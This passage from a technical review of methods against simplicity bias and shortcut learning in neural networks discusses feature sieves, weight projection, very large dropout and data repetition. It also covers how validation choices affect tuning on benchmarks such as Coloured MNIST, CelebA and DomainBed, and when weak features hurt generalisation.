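Unlike StableNet, the feature sieve from *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) does not need training examples in which the shortcut fails. It assumes that a network computes simple features in its early layers, and that these spread through the later layers and crowd out harder features.

The sieve attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer and alternates between two steps:

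1. The main network trains normally. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer, but its gradients do not reach the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
2. After a fixed number of batches, the auxiliary network freezes, and the layers below it change so that it can no longer predict the label.

The loss in the erasing step is lowest when the auxiliary network gives all $n$ classes the same probability:

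$$L_f = -\frac1n\sum_{c=1}^{n}\ln p_c .$$

With two classes, the erasing loss is 2.31 if the auxiliary network assigns 99% probability to one class and 0.69 if it assigns 50% to each. The auxiliary network's size and position determine how complex a feature it can detect, and therefore which features the sieve erases. Tiwari and Shenoy use validation accuracy to choose the network's size and position and the strength and frequency of the erasing step.

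They first tested the sieve on data in which the simple feature always predicts the label, choosing the settings on validation images with that feature randomised. On coloured digits, the sieve reached 99.5% accuracy when the colours were random, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training. It was much less successful on digits joined to photographs, where accuracy with random digits was 62.4% (standard deviation 4.6 points), compared with 58.1% for ordinary training. With random photographs, accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 100% for ordinary training. The sieve had erased the digit, but the network had learned little about the photograph in its place, since a network trained on the photographs alone can reach about 95%.

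The results on ordinary photographs look better. The tests included BAR, which has photographs of actions; ImageNet-9, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes; and ImageNet-A, which consists of natural photographs that networks trained on ImageNet get wrong. Figures are percentage accuracies, and for CelebA they cover only the images that break the link between gender and hair colour.

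| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, validation images from the training set | 35.3 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| BAR, validation images from the test set | 51.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| CelebA | 52.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| NICO, animals only | 75.9 | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9 | 36.0 | 40.0 |

The gains over ordinary training probably overstate the effect of erasing features. The sieve networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains the ImageNet-9 classes. A baseline with self-supervised pretraining followed by ordinary training scored 60.9% in the first row, 94.2% on ImageNet-9 and 34.2% on ImageNet-A. The sieve's lead over this baseline was smaller, between 4 and 6 points. On BAR with validation images from the training set, the sieve beat Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues' classifiers with different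 input gradients by about a point, which is less than the sieve's standard deviation.

Tiwari and Shenoy also trained linear classifiers on each layer of the CelebA networks to see what information it contained. With the sieve, gender was harder to predict from the upper layers and hair colour was easier. This is more direct evidence of the intended mechanism than the networks' accuracies are.

Joshi, Shah and Verma (2025) combined the two approaches in a workshop paper with the same main title as Netrapalli's slides, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They proposed a modified sieve, a penalty on correlations between units, and a self-supervised form of augmentation. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two units' standard deviations, so a network cannot reduce it just by scaling down its activations, as it can with DeCov. But they validated all three techniques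 on a custom dataset, which gives little evidence of how they compare with the methods above.

### Blocking the top singular vectors

Yunis works with weights instead of hidden features. The starting assumption is that the largest singular vectors of a network's weight matrices hold the features it relies on most. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Train a network normally until it converges.
2. For each weight matrix, find the input directions that belong to its three largest singular values, and add them to a list $V$.
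3. Reset the weights and train again, removing those directions from every gradient and from the weights themselves.
4. Repeat, adding to the list after each round.

The columns of $V$ are orthogonal unit vectors, so the projection is

$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^\top).$$

Yunis tested this on Shah and colleagues' images, which join a digit to a photograph, using a four-layer network without convolutions. After the first round, swapping the digits between the classes caused nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs made no difference. In late rounds, swapping the photographs caused more than 60% error, so the networks had started to depend on them. Ordinary validation error also rose, because the photographs are harder to classify. A linear classifier fitted to the middle layers identified the photograph with 69.3% accuracy for five late networks and 65.1% for five early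 ones. The late figure has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, though.

The method suits this dataset unusually well because, after the first round, the top singular vectors of the first layer detected digits and carried little signal from the photograph. Blocking them therefore removed the digit and left the photograph. The method would not work in the swan example, where the maximum-margin head has weights of 0.30 on colour and 0.10 on shape. Blocking that direction leaves only a multiple of $3 \times \text{shape} - \text{colour}$, which is zero for both a white swan and a black bear. The second round would have nothing to learn from, even though shape alone is enough to classify both animals.

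The projection also stopped helping at a larger scale. Yunis trained sets of ten ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, joined their hidden features, and fitted a new linear head for CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 30.4% with the projection and 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The projected networks were about as similar to one another as the randomly started ones, and Yunis suspects they had relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

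Penalising that similarity directly worked better. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two networks match in which examples they represent as similar, regardless of the order of their units. Penalising each new network's CKA with an earlier one raised accuracy to 35.7%. Because the test trained a new head on labelled CIFAR-100 images, it shows that the features were present, but not that the original heads would have used them. For language models trained on children's stories and tested on Simple English Wikipedia, several versions of the CKA penalty did not improve on random starts.

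### Very large dropout

Dropout randomly sets hidden units to zero during training. *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) applied it to the last hidden layer of pretrained networks at a rate of about 90%, far higher than usual, so the head has to classify each example from a random tenth of the units. If five units carry the same feature and a sixth carries a different one, a 90% rate removes all five 59% of the time, compared with 3% at a rate of 50%. So when the sixth unit survives, there is a 59% chance that the head has no other unit to use.

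For a linear head trained with squared error, averaging over the random masks turns dropout at rate $p$ into a penalty. Each surviving unit is multiplied by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average output the same, and the expected loss is

$$(y - w^\top h)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2 .$$

At a dropout rate of 90%, the factor in front of the sum is 9. Because the sum contains $w_i h_i$ rather than $w_i$ alone, making a feature three times as large no longer lowers the penalty for using it. Colour and shape would therefore contribute equally in the example of white swans and black bears. But five copies of a feature can still lower the penalty by dividing its contribution among them. In the copied-feature example, the best effective weights are about 4.8 to 1, almost the same as for the maximum-margin head. Dropout therefore corrects for scale but not for copies, whereas FRR does the reverse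 and the logit penalty corrects for both.

Zhang and Bottou's argument is about features that are missing, and so zero, at test time. Any positive weight on the other feature is then enough, so a ratio of 4.8 to 1 does no harm. The ratio matters much more if the copied feature turns into noise or reverses.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on four DomainBed datasets and chose the settings on held-out images from the training domains.

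| Dropout rate | VLCS | OfficeHome | PACS | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.3 | 71.4 | 87.3 | 51.0 | 72.0 |
| 50% | 79.7 | 73.1 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 73.3 |
| 90% | 80.1 | 73.6 | 88.5 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| 95% | 80.4 | 73.0 | 88.4 | 52.3 | 73.5 |

Without dropout, the best versions of weight averaging and of combining several networks each averaged 72.9%. Adding them to 90% dropout raised the average to at most 74.6%. An ordinary dropout rate of 50% gave about two thirds of the gain, so the very high rate is less essential than the title suggests.

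Pretraining mattered more than dropout. The network in the table was pretrained on ImageNet with extensive augmentation. For a network pretrained on the same images with a simpler recipe, 90% dropout raised the average only from 70.0% to 70.6%, still below ordinary fine-tuning of the better network. For a network trained from scratch on VLCS, the best dropout rate was close to zero. Zhang and Bottou conclude that large dropout helps a network use features it already has but makes it hard to create new ones. FRR-L depends on the backbone in the same way. FRR's published scores average 72.2% on these four datasets, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning of the better network, although the training setups differ.

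### Repeating the hard examples

In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the training data of language models instead of the loss. They started from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient after moving the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. They proved that, in a simplified transformer, SAM spreads early learning more evenly over the features than gradient descent does. But training with a version of SAM for language models took about six times as long as training with the standard optimiser, so they looked for a faster way to get a similar effect.

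The method briefly trains a small model with 70 million parameters and records its loss on every example at five points. It then sorts the examples into two clusters by how their losses change. Examples that the small model learns quickly presumably contain an easy feature. The other cluster, about 38% of the data, is included twice in the larger model's training data.

Gangavarapu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 mathematics problems with solutions, and measured their accuracy on six benchmarks. Three (GSM8K, MATH and NumGLUE) resemble the training data. The other three (SVAMP, DeepMind and MMLU-Math) contain different tasks, so they are a mild test of performance outside the training distribution. The table shows the average change in accuracy on each set of three, in percentage points.

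| Model | Benchmarks like the training data | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| Llama3.2-1B | +3.5 | +0.1 |
| Gemma3-1B | +3.4 | +3.0 |
| Phi2-2.7B | +2.3 | +0.6 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons on familiar tasks, but fell in four of the twelve on different tasks. Only Gemma, the weakest of the four models, gained much on both kinds of task. Gangavarapu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average over the same six benchmarks, which may inflate the results slightly. None of the benchmarks removes or reverses a known shortcut, so the gains are weak evidence that the models rely on more features.

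The difficulty of the repeated examples mattered. For Qwen and Llama, repeating the same number of random examples left average accuracy within 0.3 points of ordinary fine-tuning, and repeating easy ones lowered it by about 1.5 points. Rewriting was less reliable than repetition. Adding new problems that a language model wrote to fit the hard examples' solutions helped Llama but slightly lowered the average for Qwen and Phi2. Only about half of the new problems fell into the hard cluster. Combining rewritten and repeated examples gave Llama its best average, 31.9%, versus 30.0% for repetition alone and 28.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen, the combination was slightly worse than repetition alone.

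## How the penalty strength is tuned, and on which data

Nearly every method so far has a strength to choose, such as $\lambda$ in FRR and SD or the dropout rate. Researchers usually train with several values and keep the network that scores best on held-out data, called the tuning set. If the tuning set resembles the training data, the spurious feature still predicts the label there, so the network that relies on it most may score best. The choice will be better if the tuning set resembles the test data, but this uses information about the test data that ordinary training often doesn't have.

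### When held-out training data favour the wrong network

Pezeshki and colleagues tested SD on a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour matches the label in about 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are wrong.

| Classifier | Data like the training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the colour | 85% | 10% |
| Reads every digit perfectly | 75% | 75% |

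Selecting by in-distribution accuracy will pick a network that predicts from colour alone, which scores 85%. Using the digit as well doesn't improve on this, because the best policy on such data is to follow colour whenever the two disagree. The published SD network scored 70.0% on its training images and 68.4% on the test images, so this rule would have rejected it for scoring about 15 points lower in distribution.

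A tuning set can reverse the choice even if only some of its images are test-like. If a share $t$ of it comes from the test conditions, the colour reader scores $85 - 75t$ per cent, which falls below 75% once $t$ exceeds 13%. For the SD network, the share would have to exceed about 20%. Ten test-like images are enough to separate classifiers this different, because the colour reader would match or beat the digit reader on them less than once in a thousand tries. Choosing between two penalty strengths whose accuracies differ by a few points takes far more images.

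The same conflict occurs with text. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on three datasets, each with three kinds of shortcut. In all nine cases, ERM was more accurate in-distribution, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but IRM was more accurate when the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A researcher who relied on in-distribution validation would therefore have chosen ERM every time and had lower accuracy when the shortcut reversed.

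When both features always predict the label, held-out training data are uninformative rather than misleading. Addepalli and colleagues trained twelve variants on the ordinary joined images of digits and photographs, with and without FRR. In-distribution accuracy ranged only from 99.81% to 99.88%, while accuracy from photographs alone ranged from 51.9% to 68.1%. The variant that used the photographs best scored 99.84% in distribution, the same as plain ERM. Such held-out images can rule out a penalty strong enough to damage the classifier, but they give almost no guidance for choosing among the remaining strengths.

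### What each experiment used

The founding experiments on FRR and SD chose their settings in very different ways.

| Experiment | Basis for choosing the settings |
|---|---|
| FRR, copied-feature example | Data resembling the shifted test set |
| FRR, coloured digits and joined images | Not stated in the paper |
| FRR, DomainBed | Held-out images from the training domains |
| SD, Coloured MNIST | The test environment |
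| SD, CIFAR photographs | Mean accuracy on ordinary and perturbed images |
| SD, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy |
| SD with class-specific targets, prostate tiles with missing squares | The test split |
| SD, other prostate experiments and chest X-rays | A validation split of the training source |

In the copied-feature example, Addepalli and colleagues gave the maximum-margin classifier the same kind of tuning set as FRR, so that comparison was fair. The missing tuning details matter more for the two digit experiments. FRR-L lowered in-distribution accuracy on the coloured digits by 0.3 points, so someone choosing $\lambda$ strictly by that accuracy would have used no penalty. The experiment therefore shows that some value of $\lambda$ can raise accuracy on random colours by about 6 points, but not that a user would have found that value.

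Addepalli and colleagues' DomainBed results don't have this weakness, but they tried only eight random combinations of settings for each test domain. Each combination set a learning rate, one of three norms, and two penalty strengths, with both strengths drawn from a range covering six orders of magnitude. If the best results needed each strength to lie within one particular order of magnitude, eight independent draws would include a suitable pair only about 20% of the time. A wider search might have found a better FRR network or shown that the strengths hardly matter.

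In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that tuning SD on the test environment of Coloured MNIST is not valid in general. On CelebA, the class-specific penalty required them to tune two values for each class, four in all. The same scheme would need 3,666 values for the 1,833 answers in GQA, and Shrestha and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose them.

The medical study contains both the weakest and the strongest evidence on this point. For the tiles with missing squares, Pohjonen and colleagues tuned directly on the test split with a Bayesian search, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings. For the comparison across hospitals, they used a simple grid search and four validation patients from Helsinki, so the 9.5-point gain on the Dutch slides required no tuning on Dutch data.

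In-distribution tuning could work there because SD was slightly better even on held-out patients from the same scanner. Tuning on those patients or on data from the outside hospital would have led to the same choice. On Coloured MNIST, tuning on validation data and on test data would lead to opposite choices, because relying less on colour lowers accuracy on the validation data but raises it on the test data, where the colours are reversed. Ordinary validation is therefore most likely to reject these penalties in the situation they were designed for, where the spurious feature predicts the label very well in training.

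### Three selection rules on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed and made the selection rule part of the comparison. They argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because choosing them is itself a learning problem that needs assumptions about the test data. They compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation holds out 20% of each training domain, pools these images, and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test domain is similar to the training domains.
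- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains a network without one of the training domains, measures its accuracy there, and repeats this for each training domain. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all of them. It assumes that the test domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.
- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection, uses held-out images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 queries per method, one for each combination of settings, and no early stopping.

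"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with eight other methods on seven datasets, and repeated everything three times with new randomly chosen hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. The repetition matters because a method can score best through a lucky hyperparameter search. FRR's published standard deviations are over five random seeds, and they leave out variation from the search unless it was repeated for each seed.

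The table gives test accuracies in per cent. MMD, like CORAL, makes the hidden features of different domains more alike.

| Selection rule | Coloured MNIST, ERM | Coloured MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, ERM | Seven datasets, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

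Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed ERM's good performance under all three model-selection rules to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and noted that other methods might also benefit from these improvements.

The Coloured MNIST columns are the most relevant to regularisers. IRM scored 11.7 points higher than ERM when settings were chosen using data from the test domain, but 0.2 points lower when they were chosen using data from the training domains. The search therefore included good settings for IRM, but they could not be identified from the training domains.

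A rough calculation explains the other Coloured MNIST scores. The dataset has three domains, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, and each is used in turn as the test domain. When the 10% domain is used for testing, colour is the best predictor in the training data, and the network scores about 10%. When either of the other domains is used for testing, the training data include the 10% domain, where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. Colour is then almost useless across the pooled training data, and a network that relies on the digit's shape scores 75%. The average over the three test domains is 53%, close to ERM's 52.0%.

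Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse, although it seems better suited to a shifted test. A plausible reason is that Coloured MNIST has only two training domains, so each network trains on one. If a network trains on the 80% domain and is validated on the 10% domain, it scores 10% if it relies on colour and 50% if it has learned nothing. The rule may therefore select settings with which the network barely learns. Two scores of 50% and one of 10% average 37%, not far from the 34.2% that ERM achieved. Coloured MNIST accounts for about four fifths of the average gap between the first two rules, so the other datasets give much weaker evidence against leaving a domain out.

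On TerraIncognita, where FRR gained most, ERM scored 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with test-domain validation. The ERM search therefore included networks more than 5 points better than the one selected by training-domain validation. FRR's 54.1% also came from training-domain validation, so its advantage is not due to selection on test-domain data. But an 8-point difference is less impressive on this dataset because changing the selection rule alone can shift accuracy by 5.5 points.

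### Reweighting the tuning set

Shrestha and colleagues studied intermediate cases, in which the tuning set is neither exactly like the training data nor exactly like the test data. They kept the same validation images and changed how much each group counted. If $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training data and $\text{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group, their score is

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}.$$

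With $\alpha = 1$, each group counts in proportion to its share, as in ordinary validation. With $\alpha = 0$, all groups count equally. Setting $\alpha = 2$ exaggerates the imbalance of the training data, while $\alpha = -1$ reverses it, so the rarest group counts most.

The group accuracies that Shrestha and colleagues published for CelebA show how strongly this choice affects SD. The scores below come from applying the formula to those accuracies and the approximate group shares.

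| $\alpha$ | Weight on blond men | Standard training | SD | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 96.9 | 92.5 | Standard training |
| 1 | 0.9% | 95.1 | 92.7 | Standard training |
| 0.5 | 5% | 91.7 | 92.2 | SD |
| 0 | 25% | 80.3 | 88.6 | SD |
| −1 | 91% | 47.1 | 75.3 | SD |

SD scored more than 2 points lower on ordinary validation, which would have ruled it out, although its accuracy on blond men was 30 points higher. Giving blond men modestly more weight in the validation score reverses the decision.

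Shrestha and colleagues trained nine networks with each method, using three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. For each of seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2, they selected one of the nine and measured its test accuracy on blond men and on the other groups. They plotted the ranges without giving exact figures. Accuracy generally varied a lot on blond men and less on the other groups. Group DRO and two other methods that use bias labels varied most on blond men. The two steadiest methods, one of which was IRM, did not improve on standard training.

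This experiment varied the learning rate and weight decay across its nine networks but not the SD penalty, so it doesn't show how sensitive the results are to that penalty. On Biased MNIST, the dataset with seven spurious properties, nearly every method worked best with the same learning rate and weight decay, and accuracy dropped sharply with other values. A regulariser could therefore look useless if tested only at a badly chosen learning rate, or excellent if compared with a badly tuned baseline.

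Results can be just as sensitive to a method's own settings. Learning from Failure uses a parameter to control how strongly its first network is biased, and fixes it at 0.7. With that value, Shrestha and colleagues reached 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else. A value of 0.1 gave the best average accuracy across groups.

### How small a tuning set can be

Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires labels for the spurious feature, at least in the tuning set. Methods that train without these labels often still need them for tuning, so "no group labels" usually describes only the loss. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method in its comparison used group labels to pick the final checkpoint, including those that needed none during training.

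The labelled examples that matter most for tuning, those from minority groups, are also the rarest. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), some validation sets had only two minority-group examples, and validation scores considerably overestimated test performance. With so few examples, a network can score well by chance. A network that is right on half of all minority examples has a 25% chance of classifying both correctly. If a search compared eight such networks and their errors were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one got both right. That network would have perfect minority accuracy on the validation set despite being no better than guessing.

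With a hundred examples in the worst group and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is still 4.6 points. This is precise enough to detect SD's gain on CelebA, but not to choose between neighbouring penalty strengths. Comparing the networks on the same examples reduces the noise somewhat, but trying more settings increases the upward bias in the best score.

The most relevant measure is not always the best one for tuning. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning for worst-group loss improved the worst group when data were plentiful. With small samples, that loss was so noisy that tuning for overall loss was often more reliable. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) tested image classifiers on data with many groups and recommends tuning on the average of the three worst groups, which gave better worst-group accuracy at test time than tuning on the single worst group. In one of its settings with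 many groups, ordinary accuracy was a slightly better guide than worst-group accuracy.

These findings concern noise, which a coarser measure can reduce. They don't fix ordinary validation on data like Coloured MNIST, where it systematically gives higher scores to models that rely on colour, and using more images would not change that.

### Tuning without target data

Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that SD might not need the test environment for tuning. On Coloured MNIST, their search led them to switch the penalty on at step 450 of 2,000. They noticed afterwards that ordinary overfitting, which can be detected from held-out training data, began at the same step. Switching the penalty on when overfitting begins could become a useful rule, since overfitting on this dataset probably means that the network has begun to memorise exceptions. But the match was observed only once, after a search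 that used the test environment, and the penalty strength would still need a separate rule. A proper test would fix the starting rule in advance and apply it to new datasets.

Another reply is that several training domains can stand in for the target. Addepalli and colleagues use this to explain why in-domain validation can work on DomainBed, even without domain labels. A feature that works in only one domain helps less when the tuning set contains several.

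It depends on which domains are available, though. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Coloured MNIST. A domain where colour matched the label 70% of the time did not solve the problem in the reversed domain, since colour was still correlated with the label in the same direction in all the training data. A second reversed domain brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy. The extra domain changed both the training data and any tuning data drawn from it, but for either use, many domains that share a shortcut are no better than one.

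Newer work has not found a reliable way to choose settings from training domains alone. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, compared pooled validation with a score based on left-out domains, on PACS and a set of sentiment-analysis texts. The left-out-domain score was not consistently better on the target. Zaveri also used VLCS and OfficeHome to develop a two-step rule, which keeps the 16 best settings by pooled validation and then prefers those with high and even accuracy across left-out domains. None of the criteria gave reliable gains, although Zaveri cautions that this does not prove the rules equivalent.

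In *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026), many of the networks in the search exceeded 90% test accuracy, but selection on a held-out training domain did not choose them. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) used test images that combined familiar attributes in unfamiliar ways. Holding out one combination was usually a worse guide than ordinary validation, which itself fell 9.26% short of the best available choice on average.

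Another approach creates a shift artificially. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) arranges the training examples of each group along a line according to their hidden features. It holds out the top and bottom fifths in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the setting with the best accuracy on minority groups. The method needs group labels but no target data, and it covers only shifts along directions in which the training data already vary.

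Unlabelled target data are often easier to obtain than labelled data, and several methods use them to predict a network's accuracy, many by relying on the network's confidence. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current predictors fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations between groups and labels. This is unsurprising for confidence-based methods, since a network that relies on a shortcut can give wrong answers with complete confidence, as the ERM network did on Coloured MNIST. On PACS, where *ODP-Bench* tested each category separately and there was no strong spurious correlation between groups and labels, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.64 to 0.79.

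### Spending the same labels on the head

Labelled target data may also be easy to get. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few. If so, tuning on target-like data is realistic. But one could also train the classifier directly on the same labels, which is why they limited the number of queries to the test domain.

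The simplest way to use labelled shifted data directly is to retrain the head on it. In the copied-feature example, the head has only six weights and the uncopied feature alone classifies every shifted example correctly, so a few dozen labelled shifted examples would be enough to fit a good head without any penalty. FRR's success when tuned on such data therefore confirms the derivation but does not show a practical advantage.

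Addepalli and colleagues' results on the joined images allow a partial comparison. A new head fitted on images with shuffled digits had higher accuracy from photographs alone than the FRR-L head, by 6 points on the ERM backbone and by 9 points on the backbone trained with all of FRR's stages. However, the new head had about 10,000 weights and was fitted on a full training set of shuffled images. The two approaches may complement each other, since the best result came from a new head on the FRR backbone.

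With very few labels, tuning the penalty strength may work better than retraining the head. Choosing among eight strengths only requires ranking eight networks, whereas fitting a head requires estimating thousands of weights from features that may vary for irrelevant reasons. The DivDis results are consistent with this, since using four target labels to choose between trained heads outperformed fine-tuning on 128. Nobody appears to have published the corresponding comparison for FRR or SD, so the number of labels at which retraining becomes better than tuning is unknown.

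Retraining a head on data from the test distribution is riskier than using that data to tune a penalty. In the Coloured MNIST test set, colour gives the wrong label 90% of the time. A head retrained on such images could learn to predict the opposite of the label that colour indicates and score 90%, above the 75% of a perfect digit reader. It would score 15% on data like the original training set. Shrestha and colleagues warn that tuning on the test distribution can also produce models that are "right for the wrong reasons". The risk is smaller with a penalty because the weights are still learned from training data in which colour usually gives the right label. Last-layer retraining avoids the problem by using groups of equal size, which requires labels for the spurious feature.

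A fair test of a penalty would therefore give every method the same small set of labelled images resembling the target data. Researchers would use the set to choose the penalty strength for one network and the ordinary training settings for a second. They would retrain the head of a third network on part of the set and use the rest for tuning. A fourth network would combine the penalty with retraining. They would repeat the comparison with sets of perhaps ten to a few thousand images, and test on data where the spurious feature is uninformative as well as data where its correlation with the label reverses.

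The second network matters as much as the third, because earlier comparisons have often left it out. Ordinary training scored about 17 points higher on BAR when the validation images came from the test set, and about 32 points higher on CelebA's worst group when researchers tuned it for that group. Those differences are as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to a penalty.

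## When simplicity helps and extra features hurt

The penalties in the earlier sections rest on the idea that a network does better outside its training distribution if it uses more of the features that predict the label. Using more features helps when the dominant feature stops predicting the label but the others still do. If the extra features stop predicting it instead, a network that ignored them does better.

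### When the weak features reverse

Suppose shape gives the right label for 95% of animals, and several weaker features, such as the background or the lighting, each give it for 70%. Errors are independent across all the features. One classifier uses shape alone, and another gives every feature one vote. Reversing a feature swaps its rates of right and wrong answers, so a reversed weak feature is right 30% of the time and reversed shape is right 5% of the time.

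| Classifier | Like the training data | Weak features become coin flips | Weak features reverse | Shape reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 5.0 |
| Equal vote, shape and 4 weak features | 90.3 | 66.9 | 33.5 | 66.5 |
| Equal vote, shape and 20 weak features | 98.1 | 57.9 | 4.6 | 95.4 |

With four weak features, the equal vote is less accurate than shape alone even on data like the training set, because shape should have about three and a half times the weight of a weak feature. A vote with those weights is 95.4% accurate in training conditions, but its accuracy falls to 72.2% when the weak features reverse.

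With twenty weak features, the equal vote gains 3 points in training conditions and loses 90 if all twenty reverse. If shape never failed, the vote would be the better choice only when the chance of this reversal was below about one in thirty. The harm depends on many weak features failing together, as they might if they all came from the same hospital or camera. If only five of the twenty reverse, the vote still scores 88%.

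Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a more extreme case. One feature matches the label $y$ 95% of the time, and $d$ others are normally distributed around $\eta y$ with standard deviation 1. With $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.2 can move their means to the wrong side of zero, and the average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time.

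Choosing better weights can't avoid this conflict. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy $1-\delta$ on ordinary data has an accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

under such an attack. For $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can score no more than 19%. They found a similar pattern on MNIST digits. A linear classifier restricted to the inputs that correlated best with the label was robust without special training, and adding weaker inputs raised ordinary accuracy but lowered robustness. An attacker is a worst case, however, because few natural changes push every weak feature in the wrong direction at once.

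### Weak features can hurt without any shift

Extra features can also do harm in-distribution. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that predict a class more often than it occurs. They measured this bias as the difference between the class's predicted and actual shares.

Some of this bias is unavoidable. If three quarters of the examples belong to one class and the features barely separate the classes, the most accurate classifier predicts the common class almost every time. But Leino and colleagues also found an avoidable kind. With too little data, gradient descent gives weak features too much weight. If more of these features point towards one class than the other, the excess weights add up and the classifier predicts that class too often.

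The bias appeared in synthetic data with two equally common classes, one strong feature for each class, and many weak features that all pointed towards the same class. It grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew. It occurred with every loss tested under stochastic gradient descent, but a support vector machine trained with a different algorithm showed little of it.

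Leino and colleagues tested two remedies. Feature parity removes features that point towards the over-predicted class until both classes have the same number. The other, called "experts", keeps only the most influential features for each class and sets the remaining weights to zero. It chooses how many to keep by minimising the bias without raising the training error. The experts method usually worked better, and the table shows its results, in per cent, on two image tasks, three biomedical datasets and the synthetic data.

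| Dataset | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" label | 7.7 | 0.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, birds and frogs | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Arcene | 2.7 | 1.2 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7 | 90.2 |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| Synthetic | 24.1 | 23.6 | 74.9 | 74.8 |

(The paper's text gives the original prostate accuracy as 57.7%, but its table gives 52.7%.)

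The prostate result looks impressive because the original classifier had hardly learned anything. Its bias was as large as its error rate, so nearly all its errors went in one direction and it must have put almost every patient in the same class. The same is true of the smokers dataset. The two image results are more informative because those networks worked reasonably well to begin with. In both, the remedy removed most of the bias and slightly raised accuracy.

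The synthetic data show the risk of simply discarding weak features. Their 1,000 weak features together separate the classes so well that an ideal classifier would almost never be wrong. The trained classifier scored 74.9%, so it had used these features badly, but keeping only the strongest ones did not help.

The experts method does roughly the opposite of FRR, since it concentrates the weight on fewer features. If one of the most influential features is a shortcut, the method would keep it, which could be dangerous. Leino and colleagues tested the method only on in-distribution data, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

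Neglecting features can also produce bias. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary training on a majority and a minority group can end close to a stereotypical predictor, which learns the majority's traits and neglects features specific to the minority. They also derived a lower bound on the additional training needed to correct this. Removing weak features would make the problem worse if the minority's features were among them.

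### If the true model is the simplest

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, argue that simplicity can identify the model that works outside the training distribution. They trained an image generator on circles that varied in background, colour and size. The training images covered only four of the eight combinations, but the generator also drew the other four correctly.

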